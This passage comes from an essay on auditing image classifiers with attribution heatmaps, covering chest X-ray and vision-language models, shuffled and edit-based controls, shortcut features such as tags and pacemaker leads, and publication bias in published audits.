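Scoring each map against the wrong outline is a useful control. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports that maps from two chest X-ray classifiers clearly beat shuffled controls on every measure, so the maps depended on the particular patient. For the vision-language models it tested, no attribution method put more than 22% of its weight inside the radiologists' outlines. With one model, the correct boxes received less attention than boxes placed elsewhere.

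Some of these models may hardly use the X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models by covering the relevant region, covering an irrelevant one, or replacing the scan with another patient's. It found that models given only text could be about as accurate as models that also received the image. A heatmap can overlap perfectly with a lesion even if covering the lesion would not change the answer, so checking whether the answer depends on the lesion requires covering it.

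### From a striking map to a finding

A single map with a bright spot on the tag in a horse photograph would have been weak evidence. If a module marks an irrelevant corner by accident in 2% of images, someone who looks through 200 maps will find about four such cases, and any of them would make a persuasive illustration. Accident is no longer a good explanation if 40 maps mark the same kind of tag.

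A systematic error persists however many maps are examined. If a module tends to mark any sharp lettering, it will do so in every photograph that has some. Modules attributed importance to Clark and colleagues' planted watermarks even when there was no reason for the network to rely on them. An intervention such as cutting out the tag can correct this kind of error because it tests the classifier without the module.

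*Cross-modal triage network* (2026) is still missing this step. Experts graded 116 heatmaps from a model that judges how urgent a chest X-ray is and found that 31 (26.7%) missed the disease, mostly because the maps marked pacemaker leads and other devices. The model may have learned that patients with devices are sicker, or the maps may favour bright metal. Digitally removing the leads and checking whether the predicted urgency changes would help to decide between these explanations, with a control that removes something equally bright but harmless.

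Any edit to an image can disturb a classifier, so an audit that edits images needs a control. In the COVID-19 audit, the 1,000 random swaps were that control, and they matter as much as the marker swap. Lapuschkin and colleagues had a different control, a comparison between two classifiers. The same cut weakened one classifier's prediction and left the other's almost unchanged.

### The audits that nobody publishes

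Audits rarely make a good paper unless they expose a hidden shortcut. The famous cases therefore show that maps can lead to a real discovery, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Suppose 40 classifiers rely on a shortcut, and maps reveal it in ten of them. If auditors publish only those ten, readers don't see the 30 failures. The published record would look the same if maps had revealed the shortcut in ten of only 12 such classifiers, although the success rate would be 83% instead of 25%. Auditors also seldom publish false alarms, where an intervention refutes the suspected shortcut.

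The aeroplane padding is a rare documented case of a flaw that an audit missed, and it was found only because the same team later clustered the maps. The successful audits also drew on information that other auditors may lack. DeGrave and colleagues knew before they computed any maps that the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, and their networks had already failed at other hospitals. Adebayo and colleagues' experiments suggest that maps are much less useful to someone who doesn't already suspect a problem.

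Comparisons that score every case are less prone to this bias. Chapagai and colleagues fixed their main hypotheses in advance and reported that the maps added almost nothing. Audits of single classifiers could come closer to that standard by stating how many maps the auditors examined, which suspicions they tested and which edits had no effect.
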